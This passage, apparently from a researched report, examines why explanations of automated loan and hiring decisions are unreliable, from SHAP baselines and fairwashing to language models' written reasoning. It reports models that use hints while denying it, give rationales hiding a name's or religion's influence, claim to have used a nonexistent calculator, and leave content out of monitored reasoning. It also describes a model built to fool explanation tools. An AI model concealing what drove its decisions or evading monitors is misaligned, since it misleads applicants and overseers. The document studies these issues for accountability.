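This choice could keep the applicant from getting a loan. Suppose the default belongs to somebody with a similar name. Correcting the record would get her approved, but a letter that used the top row would mention only her income, so she would have no reason to look for the mistake. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, produced the same effect with an artificial dataset of two population groups. Comparing a person with everyone instead of only their own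 group moved almost all the credit from one fact to another.

### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". This is the kind of explanation the EU Court of Justice suggested might be enough in the Austrian phone contract case. In its strict form, the method looks for

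the smallest ‖v‖ such that decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

where x stands for the applicant's facts, v for a change to them, and ‖v‖ for the size of the change. In practice, programs use shortcuts that may not find the smallest one.

The applicant with a low income and a default has two counterfactuals, since either a high income or a clean record would have been enough. People with more facts on file can have far more counterfactuals. In a standard dataset of German loan applicants, with 20 facts about each, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person under a common type of black-box model.

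Picking the smallest change that would have reversed a decision requires comparing quantities that have no common scale. Suppose an applicant would have succeeded with either €5,000 more income or three fewer late payments. If the program measures income in thousands of euros, the income change has a size of 5 and the late payment change, with a size of 3, is smaller. If it measures income in tens of thousands, the income change has a size of 0.5 and is the smaller of the two.

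A lender can also choose among true counterfactuals to protect itself. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice her income, without mentioning that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group.

### How often the methods disagree

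*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, which had only seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, possibly because it had 20 facts to rank. They also tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about a simpler model. But some pairs agreed closely. On photographs, LIME and the version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

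The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements at work. One remembered two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan. In a separate study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

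These were small groups, and disagreement alone doesn't prove that any method is wrong. The table of baselines shows how correct computations can conflict. But a lender can still run several methods and send the applicant whichever result it prefers.

One proposed remedy is to train the model so that different methods give similar explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much the methods disagree. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but several methods can agree on a misleading explanation. Günther and colleagues cite later work showing that developers can exploit the differences between methods to build models whose explanations always look harmless.

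### Making a biased model look harmless

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair. In its hypothetical example, people sue a company over unfair decisions and demand to know how it made them. The company trains a simple model that copies most of the real decisions but treats different groups more equally, then presents this model as the explanation.

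Their program extends CORELS, the method that Rudin helped to develop for finding short lists of rules. It looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × share of decisions that differ from the real model's + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A higher β produces rules that look fairer but match the real model less closely. The program generates many lists of such rules, and the company picks a convenient one.

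On American census data, the real model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen stand-in had a gap of about 6 points and matched 91 per cent of the real model's predictions. On the Florida data from ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, the stand-in cut the racial gap from 17 points to 8 but matched only 75 per cent of predictions. Anyone who could compare that stand-in with many real decisions would notice that the two often disagreed.

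A person who complains alone is easier to mislead, because the explanation only has to fit one case. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at women who had received an unfavourable prediction from the census model, in cases where the model treated similar men and women unequally. With the highest β they tried, they found rules for each woman that gave her the same prediction but treated those similar men and women equally. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such stand-ins can also justify later decisions about new people, which makes them harder to detect.

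A company can also mislead people who run the explanation method themselves. LIME and SHAP both test a model on invented people, and random changes often produce unrealistic ones, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 30 years. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to tell real records from invented ones and used it to switch between two rules:

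- if the record looks real, decide by race or gender
- if the record looks invented, decide by something harmless

On the COMPAS data, the biased rule used only race, and the harmless one used a made-up fact unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up fact as most important for every defendant in the test, and the deception worked on SHAP for 84 per cent of them. On the German loan data, where the biased rule used gender, the deception worked for 91 per cent of people with LIME and 85 per cent with SHAP.

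The version of the trick for SHAP sometimes misclassified real people as invented ones, so it followed the biased rule in only 91 per cent of real COMPAS cases and 80 per cent of the German ones. A model built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, so an inspector who used an unexpected method might have caught it. Researchers have also worked on defences against these attacks, including the one in *SHLIME* (2025). The experiments used standard research datasets and show what a dishonest company could do, not that any company has done it. But a lender that picks a convenient baseline does not need this trick, and defences against forged explanations would not stop it.

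### What a recipient can learn from one letter

Bordt and colleagues call a situation adversarial when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. A developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most revealing explanation, but a bank that expects a refused applicant to sue wants one the applicant can't use against it. They conclude that post-hoc methods are useful when the two sides share an interest, and trivial or harmful in adversarial situations. A bank may also write to a refused applicant only once, so it has less to lose by misleading her than someone who needs the same audience to trust repeated explanations.

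The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the baseline data and the model. The choice of model can affect the explanation even if the other choices are fixed. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on a diabetes dataset and found that they agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet SHAP could give different explanations for a patient on whom the models agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations for a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same type of model trained on random labels.

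Günther and colleagues (revised November 2026) give a theoretical reason for these problems. They call an explanation informative if the recipient can learn something from it about how the model treats other cases that she couldn't have worked out from the decision alone. They prove that several popular methods fail this test if the model may be arbitrarily complex. SHAP, for example, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow.

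Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more income. She will probably assume that €6,000 more would also have worked, but a model with no restrictions on its shape might approve people at one income and refuse them at a slightly higher one. The bank could rule this out by guaranteeing that more income never lowers a score. Günther and colleagues suggest adding this kind of information about how stable the model or the explanation is. The applicant would then have to trust the guarantee, or someone would have to check it.

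Real models have finite complexity, so some of their explanations may be informative despite the proof. But an applicant who receives only a letter doesn't know how complex the model is, so they can't tell how much to infer from its explanation. Collecting a few more explanations doesn't help much either, because the negative results extend to any finite number of them.

A large group of applicants could pool their letters to check whether the explanations fit the decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculated how many letters they would need. A local explanation applies to a region of similar people, and the group can test it only if other members are in that region. The number of letters needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region covers one applicant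 in 10,000, the group needs at least on the order of 10,000 letters.

The regions can be far smaller than that. In an artificial example with d facts per person, any explanation of one common type either misdescribes at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 facts, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Explanations may be easier to check on real loan data, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can audit some explanations when there are few facts. Their analysis also doesn't cover Shapley values. Still, a consumer group that collects thousands of refusal letters will find it much easier to test whether a bank refuses one group of applicants more often than to test whether the reasons in the letters are true.

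More encouragingly, *XAudit* (2022) reports that explanations can considerably reduce the average number of questions an auditor has to ask a model. But the paper leaves incorrect explanations to future research, and a suspicious auditor has to allow for them.

### Prescribing the method and the baseline

A regulator could require every lender to use the same method, settings and baseline. This would stop lenders from running several methods and picking the most convenient result, and it would let applicants compare letters from different lenders.

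The regulator would still have to choose a baseline, and there is no correct one. If it chose all approved applicants, the share of the decision attributed to the default in the example would depend on how many of them had clean records. The applicant would learn about the bank's other customers, but she needs to know what would have changed her own result.

A better rule for her would make the lender list every fact that would have reversed the refusal if it alone had been different. The list would include her income and the default. But it would be empty for anyone who has to change two facts at once, like the applicant at the bank that penalises either a new address or a new job.

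A fixed method also lets the bank choose among equally accurate models that produce different reasons. It might even help a dishonest bank, because Slack and colleagues' deception worked best when they knew which method the inspector would use. A regulator could prescribe one method for letters and let inspectors use others without notice.

### Giving an auditor access to the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that only an auditor with more access to the model than applicants have could verify the explanations. Bordt and colleagues agree that an auditor could learn a lot with that access, but argue that she should then ignore the bank's explanations. If she can submit cases to the model, she can test it directly for discrimination, using data she has chosen.

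She would have to choose that data carefully. A model like the one Slack and colleagues built would produce fair decisions for test cases that looked invented and discriminate only against real applicants. Access to the source code would help her find the code that switches between the two behaviours, though a large neural network could be trained to behave the same way without any such code being visible.

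Even with full access, the auditor could not certify that an explanation was the right one. She could confirm that the bank had run SHAP correctly with its stated baseline, but in the income and default example she would have to accept any of the three rows. She would also struggle to argue that the bank should have used a different, equally accurate model. An audit can therefore establish whether the system discriminates or makes too many mistakes, but it may not give a particular applicant a better explanation of why she was refused.

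### Cryptographic proofs

A bank can prove certain things about its model without showing the model to anyone. Yadav and colleagues designed ExpProof for customers who suspect that a bank uses one model to make decisions and a less objectionable one to explain them.

The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model's weights but ties the bank to them. When a customer applies, the bank sends her the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces her that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the model it had committed to, without revealing the weights. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the process that generates LIME's neighbours, so the bank can't pick convenient ones.

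In tests on three standard datasets, with neural networks and ordinary LIME, the bank's computer took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the customer's took about 0.12 seconds to check it. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, and the forests had five or six trees. A bank using a forest of 500 trees would probably need much more computation, because the proof has to cover the model's answer for every invented neighbour. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) studies ways to prove, with less computation, that an output came from the stated model.

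The proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, but not that the procedure gives a faithful explanation. A bank could commit to a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats invented ones fairly, run LIME honestly, and prove that it computed the harmless-looking explanation correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this manipulation, and that preventing it requires a proof of how the bank trained the model.

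*ZKBoost* (2026) develops such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method for building ensembles of decision trees. A bank can use it to show that it trained its model with the standard procedure on a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the model or the data. This would rule out the possibility that the bank secretly changed the procedure to reward innocent explanations. The proof would not show that the dataset was accurate or fair, and the bank could still have chosen records that lead to a biased model.

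Cryptography also cannot settle which baseline to use. A similar system for Shapley values could produce a valid proof for each of the table's three rows, and the applicant would receive whichever one the bank had committed to in advance.

### Requiring a justification

Górski's 2026 proposal that lenders should justify their decisions is based on a distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they defend it. A judge must set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity that produced the decision. A judge who relies on an expert also can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Similarly, a bank that relies on a credit score would have to explain why the applicant's circumstances justify a refusal under the law and the bank's own terms.

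Górski bases this on the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles consumers to a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data. This threshold is lower than in the GDPR cases because the score doesn't have to be decisive. The directive also lets consumers give their own view, and Górski argues that to do so they need reasons they can dispute, which a list of LIME weights doesn't provide.

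A justification is easier to contest than a Shapley value. If a bank tells an applicant it refused her a loan because someone on a low income with a past default is unlikely to keep up the payments, she can reply that the default isn't hers, or that her rent has just fallen. A court can also decide whether the reason is lawful without understanding the model.

But a good reason for a refusal may not be the reason the model refused. A bank whose model penalises people from a certain neighbourhood could cite low income as the reason for each refusal, as long as the applicant's income was low. The stand-in rules in the fairwashing experiments work similarly, and Aïvodji and colleagues call the technique "rationalization". Busuioc and colleagues object to explanations that outsiders cannot check, and their objection applies equally to justifications. Górski also suggests that language models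 could draft justifications, with a layer of fixed rules to guard against false statements. This would make plausible reasons very easy to produce.

A bank's reason for refusing an applicant is easier to test if the bank has to state it as a general rule and apply it to everyone. If the bank says it refused a woman because she earns less than €20,000 and has a past default, an auditor can check whether it approved applicants with the same income and a default. A few exceptions might have good reasons, but if most of them come from one neighbourhood, the bank has probably left something out of its explanation.

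## Why a language model's account of its own decision is hard to verify

LIME and Shapley values need a separate program to explain a model's decision, but a language model can write the explanation itself, in fluent sentences about the applicant's own circumstances. Some banks already use language models to draft loan memos. According to survey results cited in *Monocultural Biases* (2026), 62 per cent of UK companies use AI for hiring, though not all of that AI will be language models.

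Suppose the bank gives a language model the car loan applicant's form, credit file and bank statements, and asks it to approve or refuse the loan and give reasons. The model calculates a probability for every word, or part of a word, that could come next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The same process produces both the decision, "refuse", and the reason, "because her debts are high for her income". The bank receives them together and may treat the reason as a record of how the model reached the decision.

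Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text, and later to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly. In both stages the model can learn what a good reason for refusing a loan sounds like. Developers don't normally compare the stated reason with the calculation behind the decision in either stage, because nobody has a readable version of that calculation. A model can therefore learn to give more convincing explanations that are no more accurate about how it made its decisions.

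### Reasons written before and after the answer

If the model writes "refuse" before its reasons, the written reasons can't have caused the decision, because they did not exist yet. The model is continuing a text that already contains a refusal, and a sensible reason for refusing is the natural continuation. This rationale may still be correct, since the applicant's debts could have influenced both the decision and the sentence about it, but the order of writing gives no evidence of this.

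Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. But the application is also part of the input, so the applicant's name can influence the answer directly. The name can also influence the reasoning. For otherwise identical applications, the model may write mostly about the applicant's debts under one name and mostly about her steady job under another. The reasoning would then be a real cause of the decision, but a reader would not learn from it that the name had influenced the decision.

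The bank may not even see the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogued vendors' documentation in May, found that OpenAI gave its customers summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. A bank that receives only a summary has to trust that the summary, which is also generated text, leaves out nothing important.

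### Changing one cue

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its decision without looking inside the model. They change one detail of the input, called a cue, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

Suppose an auditor runs each of 1,000 job applications through a model twice, changing only the name. The decision changes for 80 of them. The explanations for 4 of those 80 mention the name, so the disclosure rate is 4 ÷ 80, or 5 per cent. The other 920 applications don't count towards the rate because they give no evidence that the name mattered.

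Some of the 80 changes may be accidents. Programs usually pick a language model's words partly at random, so the same application can get a different answer the second time. Accidents should favour each name about equally often. If 60 of the changes favour one name and 20 favour the other, the auditor can apply McNemar's test, which squares the difference and divides it by the total:

(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

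Chance alone produces a result above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so 20 is strong evidence that the name matters. A split of 45 to 35 would give 1.25, so the auditor could not rule out chance.

Chance changes also distort the disclosure rate. If chance caused 20 changes in each direction, the name caused only 40 of the 80, and the other 40 explanations had nothing to disclose. Four mentions in the 40 cases the name did cause would be a disclosure rate of 10 per cent, so most explanations would still have left the name out.

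### Hints in exam questions

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this test for modern language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes how researchers add text to a question to suggest a particular answer. The added text considerably shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

Chen and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, and concluded in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that these chains don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Researchers have also documented reasoning models that used a hint in a question to answer it but denied seeing any hint.

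How much a model discloses about what influenced its answer depends heavily on which text someone reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an answer from one of 12 open-weight reasoning models.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In both | about 32% |
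| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning acknowledged the hint in almost nine out of ten cases, but the answer did so in only about a third. A bank that copied the answer's rationale into a refusal letter would send its customer the less revealing text.

These rates varied widely between models and types of hint, so a lender can't assume they apply to its own system. Hints in exam questions may also be unusually easy to notice, because a sentence that gives away the answer is out of place there. Every loan application has a name on it, and a model might be less likely to comment on something so ordinary.

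### Tests on loans and job applications

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran cue tests on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided on 2,500 invented loan applications, 1,336 job applications and 1,500 university applications. Another language model suggested attributes that might matter and wrote each application with and without the attribute. The researchers reported an "unverbalized bias" when McNemar's test showed that an attribute had a clear effect and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the decisions that changed.

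In one test, researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion, a net difference of about 92 of the 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one of these cases, it refused one version of an application and approved the other, although the applicant's debts and income were identical. It explained the refusal by calling the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem, and the approval by saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable alone. Someone who received the refusal would conclude that she had to pay off debt, although a different sentence about religion would have been enough to get the loan approved.

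The researchers also found effects of gender, ethnicity, English proficiency and the formality of an applicant's writing that the models did not mention. Most were between 2 and 5 percentage points. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic influence and leave open whether it is unfair. A lender might defend some of these influences, but it would first have to know about them, and it would not have learned of them from the models' reasoning.

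Training a model to reason did not clearly help. The researchers compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model without this training. On loan applications, they discarded 97.0 per cent of attributes for one model and 97.2 per cent for the other because the model had mentioned them, and they found the same number of unmentioned biases in each.

A model can mention a demographic detail and still give a false account of how it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographic details much more often than the other models. For one attribute related to race, it did so in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But on loan applications it called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", which Arcuschin and colleagues count as a mention. A model that writes that ethnicity is irrelevant but still favours one ethnic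 group therefore passes the disclosure test with a false explanation.

To check their method, the researchers told a model to apply a particular bias without mentioning it in its reasoning. The method detected the hidden bias in 34 of 40 trials. It missed the other six because the program that searched for mentions of the bias wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention. The method also cannot test a cue that neither the researchers nor their software identified.

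It can also be hard to change only one cue. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but different names, pronouns and descriptive words. Five older models then estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. In the models and roles where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Descriptive words, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women, accounted for the rest.

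The written rationales also described the female versions with more adjectives suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting drive, largely because the models picked up the descriptive words in the CVs. A manager reading one would probably take it for an assessment of the candidate.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that every unmentioned gender bias favoured women, while Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. These results are compatible because the studies used different models, and one tested decisions while the other tested salary estimates. An employer who has tested a model on interview decisions therefore can't assume that its salary advice is unbiased, or biased in the same direction.

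### How a model adds 36 and 59

A cue test can show that an explanation left something out, but not what the model did instead. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59 without writing down any steps. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

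Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The same could easily happen with loans. Bankers have written many explanations that cite income, debt and missed payments, and a model can reproduce that kind of explanation whatever led it to refuse a loan.

The researchers also found written steps that did match the model's internal activity. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model first worked out the square root of 64, as its text indicated. The full paper, on Anthropic's research site Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not easily calculate, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing. When they gave it a hint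 about the answer, it worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The style of the text did not show which working was real and which was invented.

These are a few examples from an older model, so they show that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but not how often it is. The tools also captured only a fraction of the model's calculation. Tracing it took hours of work even for inputs of a few dozen words, so a bank could not do this for every loan file.

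A model can give a false account without trying to deceive anyone. It may be unable to detect how it added the numbers, just as people cannot observe most of what happens in their brains. This distinction matters to a developer because rewarding a model for honesty will not help it report something it has no access to. For the applicant, the letter is equally unreliable whether or not the model was trying to deceive.

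Limited access also affects counterfactual explanations, the kind that the EU Court of Justice suggested might be enough. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues, who found that language models could not reliably produce the smallest change that would reverse a decision, because they changed either too much or too little. The bank can at least check this type of statement. If the model writes that €5,000 more income would have secured the loan, the bank can add €5,000 to the application and rerun it several times. A successful check would show that the statement about income was true, but it would not rule out that the applicant's name also affected the decision.

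### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

People who defend written reasoning point out that some tasks are too long for a model to do without it. If the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later, the text is part of the calculation, and a reader learns something about how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues (2025) with distinguishing this kind of reasoning from the kind that merely rationalises an answer.

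There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors who saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than those who read its reasoning, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models struggled to shape their reasoning when asked, which makes their reasoning harder for them to disguise.

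Some researchers also object to the cue test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because every explanation leaves something out and an omission is not the same as a false statement. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a low disclosure rate as proof that the rest of the reasoning is invented. It is less help to American lenders, who must include every principal reason in a refusal letter. If a sentence about religion reversed the decision, a letter that mentions only debt omits the reason the applicant most needed to know.

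Even the reasoning a model has to write out to reach its answer can be incomplete. A model might need to write out an applicant's monthly payments to calculate that they come to 42 per cent of her income, but her name could still influence whether it treats 42 per cent as acceptable. The arithmetic would be genuine and easy to check, but the bias would be in a judgement that takes only a few words.

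Deciding on an ordinary loan probably doesn't require much written reasoning, and models need less of it than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

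An institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. Earlier models had managed at most about six minutes. These are estimates of difficulty in mathematics and do not translate directly into loan applications. But if a model can do that much without writing anything down, it is hard to argue that it must write out its reasons to compare one applicant's income with her debts.

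Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to. They still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, but reasoning about a car loan would rarely be that long. AISI tested models only under explicit instructions and has no figures on how often they leave out such content in ordinary use. Still, a lender that wanted the reasoning to look harmless could give such instructions.

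Testing may affect what a model writes. In 96 per cent of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 produced reasoning about whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. An auditor who submits 1,000 pairs of obviously artificial applications might therefore measure a disclosure rate that differs from the rate for real applications.

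OpenAI researchers expect the problem to grow. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text during their initial training, and with some changes to their design. Later training by trial and error can improve their control over what they write, as can training on text written by other models. The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect measures of how far people can rely on the written reasoning, but both suggest that it is less reliable in more capable models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that better text prediction improves reasoning without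 writing, and asks all leading developers to publish the corresponding figures for their models.

### One applicant and one letter

An applicant whose letter doesn't mention her name learns almost nothing about whether her name decided the outcome. In the example of the 1,000 job applications, suppose for simplicity that the name decided all 80 of the cases that changed. Before she opens the letter, the chance that her name decided the outcome is 8 per cent. Four of the 80 letters mention the name, which leaves 996 that don't. The name decided 76 of those 996 cases, so if her letter doesn't mention her name, the chance falls to 7.6 per cent.

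To learn more, she would have to run the cue test on her own application, using the same version of the model, the bank's exact instructions and settings, and everything else the bank gave the model about her. Few banks would share these, and the vendor may have replaced that version by the time she complains.

With all of this, she would still need many runs. Suppose the model approves her application 45 per cent of the time under her own name and 55 per cent of the time under another. If she tries each name once, there is a 30 per cent chance (0.55 × 0.55) that only the application under the other name is approved, but also a 20 per cent chance (0.45 × 0.45) that only the one under her own name is. She would need several hundred runs under each name to detect the difference reliably. Even then, she would know how her name affects the odds of approval, but not whether it decided the outcome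 of the run that produced her letter.

An auditor with access to the model could measure how much names affect its decisions overall and how rarely its explanations mention them. But the auditor would have to rerun each case many times to find out which of the letters that don't mention names are misleading.

The applicant could also apply to another bank and compare the two letters. But *Monocultural Biases* warns that language models from different companies may share biases, which could shut some groups out of many employers at once. Lenders that use such models could have the same problem. A second refusal that also cited her debts would then seem to confirm the first, even if both models had responded to her name.

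## Why people over-trust explanations

In many experiments, explanations have made people more willing to agree with a system whether it was right or wrong. Suppose the bank has a loan officer check each of its language model's recommendations before it refuses anyone. He reads the model's reasons and can overrule it. The bank expects the reasons to help him catch the model's mistakes, but they could also make him more likely to accept them.

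### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually report over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. In the invented example below, people review 100 yes-or-no decisions by an AI that is right in 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
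| Right outputs accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 15% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 45% | 75% |
| Correct final decisions | 79 | 81 |

Because there are only two possible answers, a reviewer who rejects a wrong output reaches the right one. The reviewers therefore make 68 + 11 = 79 correct decisions without explanations and 76 + 5 = 81 with them. But if all 20 wrong outputs are refusals of creditworthy people, the reviewers overturn 11 of those refusals without explanations and only 5 with them. A bank that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations had worked.

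The reviewers have also become worse at telling good advice from bad. They accepted right outputs 40 percentage points more often than wrong ones without explanations, but only 20 points more often with them. Their score still rises because right outputs are four times as common as wrong ones. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, explanations add 0.10 × p to accuracy and subtract 0.30 × (1 − p), so accuracy improves only if p is above 0.75. With an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower the score from 73 to 67.

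Explanations can raise people's accuracy in an experiment just by making them agree more often with an accurate AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies in favour of explanations had mostly tested AIs that were much better than people at the task. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying it.

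*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared simpler and richer displays of advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. With the richest display, people accepted correct advice 77.4 per cent of the time, up from 67.8 per cent with the simplest. They also accepted wrong advice more often, 64.6 per cent of the time compared with 56.2 per cent. This is almost exactly what would happen if people agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right.

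### Why people accept wrong advice

People tend to defer to automated systems and check less when they use one, which psychologists call automation bias. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes two resulting errors: failing to act because the system raised no alarm, and following its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. London police officers, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The bias also affects experts, and has persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. According to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), it is especially strong when people have a lot to think about, such as a loan officer with a long queue of files.

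Automation bias occurs even when a system gives no explanation. An explanation may add to it if people take its presence as a sign of competence, as Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggest in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the system is. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found some support for this with an image classifier in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*. People underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. If people judge accuracy partly by how sensible the explanations sound, they will trust a language model that writes well more than its accuracy warrants.

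Checking an explanation also takes more effort than accepting it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is often a choice people make by weighing that effort against what they might gain. If reading an explanation critically takes as long as doing the task, many people won't bother.

An explanation can make people feel they have understood something when they have learned nothing. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, using empty explanations modelled on the photocopier experiment, in which "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real reason. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. A mock app recommended salad for lunch.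 Ten people got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

Eight of the ten people given empty explanations said they felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group given real explanations and two in the group given none. Four people in each of the groups given explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

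The groups were too small for a statistical test, and the supposedly empty explanation of the meals did promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. This promise alone might have persuaded some people to choose the salad. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues got a different result in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, where people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. Empty explanations may be less persuasive to people who already have an opinion.

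### When the explanation is the real calculation

Even an accurate, informative explanation can make people worse at catching mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, for either two or eight facts about each apartment. The weights were the model's whole calculation, so the explanation was completely faithful.

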